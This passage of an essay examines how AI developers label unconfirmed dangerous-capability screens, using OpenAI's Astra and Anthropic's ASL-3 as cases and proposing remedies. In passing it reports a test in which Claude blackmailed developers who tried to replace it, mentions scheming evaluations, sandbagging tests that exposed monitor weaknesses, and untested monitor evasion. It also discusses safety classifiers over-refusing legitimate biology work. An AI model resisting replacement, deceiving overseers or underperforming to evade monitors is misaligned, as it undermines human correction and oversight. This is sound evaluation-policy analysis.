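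Some wording is less careful. In Astra's system card, OpenAI first writes that it "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, and only later explains that the classification is precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a life-science model, reports that the evaluations "met our threshold for High capability." That may summarize the scores fairly, but a reader could easily think someone had confirmed the danger.

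Even careful wording can confuse people. A reader quoted in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but the company's knowledge differs, which matters to anyone using the classification as evidence of what models can do.

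### What does acting early gain and cost?

The best argument for precaution is that safeguards take time to build. Anthropic had expected since its previous model that it might soon need ASL-3, and acting early let it develop and test the protections before they were essential. Astra is a stronger example, because if OpenAI had waited to confirm the model's Critical hacking ability before tightening its controls, its staff would have worked with the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

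A mistaken precaution is also easier to undo than a mistaken arrest. If a trial clears the model, the developer can loosen a classifier the next day, but a person wrongly jailed for three months can't get that time back.

Precaution still has drawbacks, and they fall mostly on biologists. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 classifiers may sometimes affect legitimate requests. It tried to limit this by targeting long, detailed help with making weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up. A low overall rate of false alarms can hide a high rate among biologists. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 of a million harmless conversations, or 0.1%. If 5,000 of the million are about laboratory biology, and these account for half of the blocked conversations, then the classifier blocks 10% of the laboratory biology conversations.

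OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of its High-level biology tests. Those tests cover laboratory troubleshooting, which ordinary virologists also need help with. The refusals don't show how many researchers Astra turns away in practice, because the test questions concentrate on sensitive subjects. A developer could find out by having biologists review a random sample of refusals.

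Treating a screening result as a conclusion also gives the developer less reason to run the confirmatory test. OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity 25 days after suspecting it, but its models have had a precautionary High classification in biology for more than a year. Much of the difference arises because an attack on a browser can succeed within days, while a laboratory trial takes far longer. Incentives probably matter too. Once the safeguards are in place, confirming the danger changes little for the developer, and a negative result from a small trial is too weak to justify removing the safeguards.

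Other organizations would gain more from the answer. Companies without such safeguards need to know whether similar models are dangerous, and governments need to know this when deciding whether to require those safeguards. Laboratory results would also show whether the biology benchmarks are worth using. Governments or industry bodies therefore have good reason to help pay for trials that no single developer has much incentive to run.

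If a developer classifies every new model as High because it cannot rule out dangerous capabilities, the label no longer distinguishes between models. Safety then depends on the safeguards, which developers test with automated attacks. Those tests are also screens. A developer that responds cautiously to a positive capability screen can still make a mistake if it treats failed attacks as proof that its safeguards work.

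### From "cannot rule out" to "hits"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities," and called its evaluations preliminary. The next day, the technology site iClarified published *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026). iClarified accurately wrote in the page's description that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but anyone who saw only the headline would have thought OpenAI had confirmed it.

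Other outlets kept the uncertainty in their headlines. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, both used "may," which is shorter than "hits," so the mistake was avoidable. Three headlines are too few to show how common the mistake is.

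The headline's claim turned out to be true when OpenAI announced on September 1 that it "now" believed Astra met the threshold, but it still wasn't a good report of what anyone knew on August 8. Gemini 3 Pro had crossed Google's alert threshold for hacking the year before, and Google then judged it to be below the critical level, so a headline saying it had "hit" that level would have been wrong.

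Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports a similar problem with tests for *scheming*, in which a model deceives people in pursuit of its own goals. It says people have interpreted many of the results in headline-grabbing ways that don't fully reflect their limits. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind partly blamed researchers, who he thinks often interpret "cherry-picked results." Developers can also contribute by publishing too little. After wide coverage of a test in which Claude blackmailed developers who tried to replace it, one reader looked for details in Anthropic's system card and found only a few lines, though Anthropic later published a separate study.

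Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. In early August, the claim in the headline was that Astra had reached a defined level of ability. OpenAI's preliminary tests and expert opinions made this plausible but did not establish it, and a reader could have seen this in OpenAI's short announcement.

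### Which remedies are in use?

The simplest remedy is to label an unconfirmed result as *presumptive*. Developers already use phrases such as "cannot rule out" and "precautionary," but inconsistently. A fixed label, such as "screen positive, unconfirmed," would be harder to omit. Developers could put it beside the classification wherever it appears, including in the summary, and name the test that would confirm or refute the result. A clean result also needs a label, such as "no failures found in these settings." OpenAI added that kind of warning to Astra's card only after release.

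Neither Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4 nor OpenAI's biology assessment of Astra set a deadline for confirmatory testing. The closest thing to one is the schedule for Anthropic's Risk Reports, which requires the company to revisit its reasoning every three to six months but not to run a new confirmatory test.

A deadline needs a rule for what happens if the developer misses it. Keeping the safeguards in place would be better than letting them expire, because expiry would mean that delay left a possibly dangerous model less protected. The rule should also require the developer to publish what it had done, why it had no answer and when it expected one. Since a large trial can take longer than a model stays current, it would make sense to set one deadline for a group of similar models instead of one for each model.

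Checking a random sample of negative results would address false clearance. Researchers sometimes do this for graders, but the main company frameworks don't require it for models that a screen has cleared.

Suppose a developer clears ten updates a year and sends two of them, chosen at random, for expert testing. If one of the ten was dangerous, the developer would have only a 20% chance of picking it. After five years of testing without finding a dangerous one, up to a quarter of the cleared updates could still be dangerous. The checks would be a poor way to measure how often a rare error occurs, but they would still be worth doing because they might uncover a kind of failure nobody had thought to look for.

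Developers can learn more quickly by testing models with a known hidden ability than by waiting for a real case, much as federal agencies send blind samples to drug-testing laboratories. OpenAI's underperformance tests work this way, and they revealed a weakness in its monitors. But a model instructed to underperform may behave differently from one that does so without being told to.

Publishing the results of both tiers is the most widely adopted remedy, though developers still do it unevenly. In cybersecurity, OpenAI published Astra's benchmark scores along with the results of expert-led attacks and Irregular's tests. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives both benchmark results and experts' assessments of a version without refusal training or other safeguards.

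Publishing results with and without safeguards also helps. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of questions about dangerous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of a set of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged only by their knowledge scores, the two would have looked equally risky. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but knew much less than o1, so refusal rates alone would not have shown that o1 would be more useful to someone who got past the safeguards. Bowen and colleagues tested only a few models and chose their risk cutoffs arbitrarily, but the example shows why readers need both numbers.

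Readers also need to know how the testing was done. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) urged developers to be more open where their reporting was limited. Astra's system card includes some of this context. It reports that Apollo had three days to test the model, with visible reasoning and fast access on two of those days, and that UK AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitors while working as an agent.
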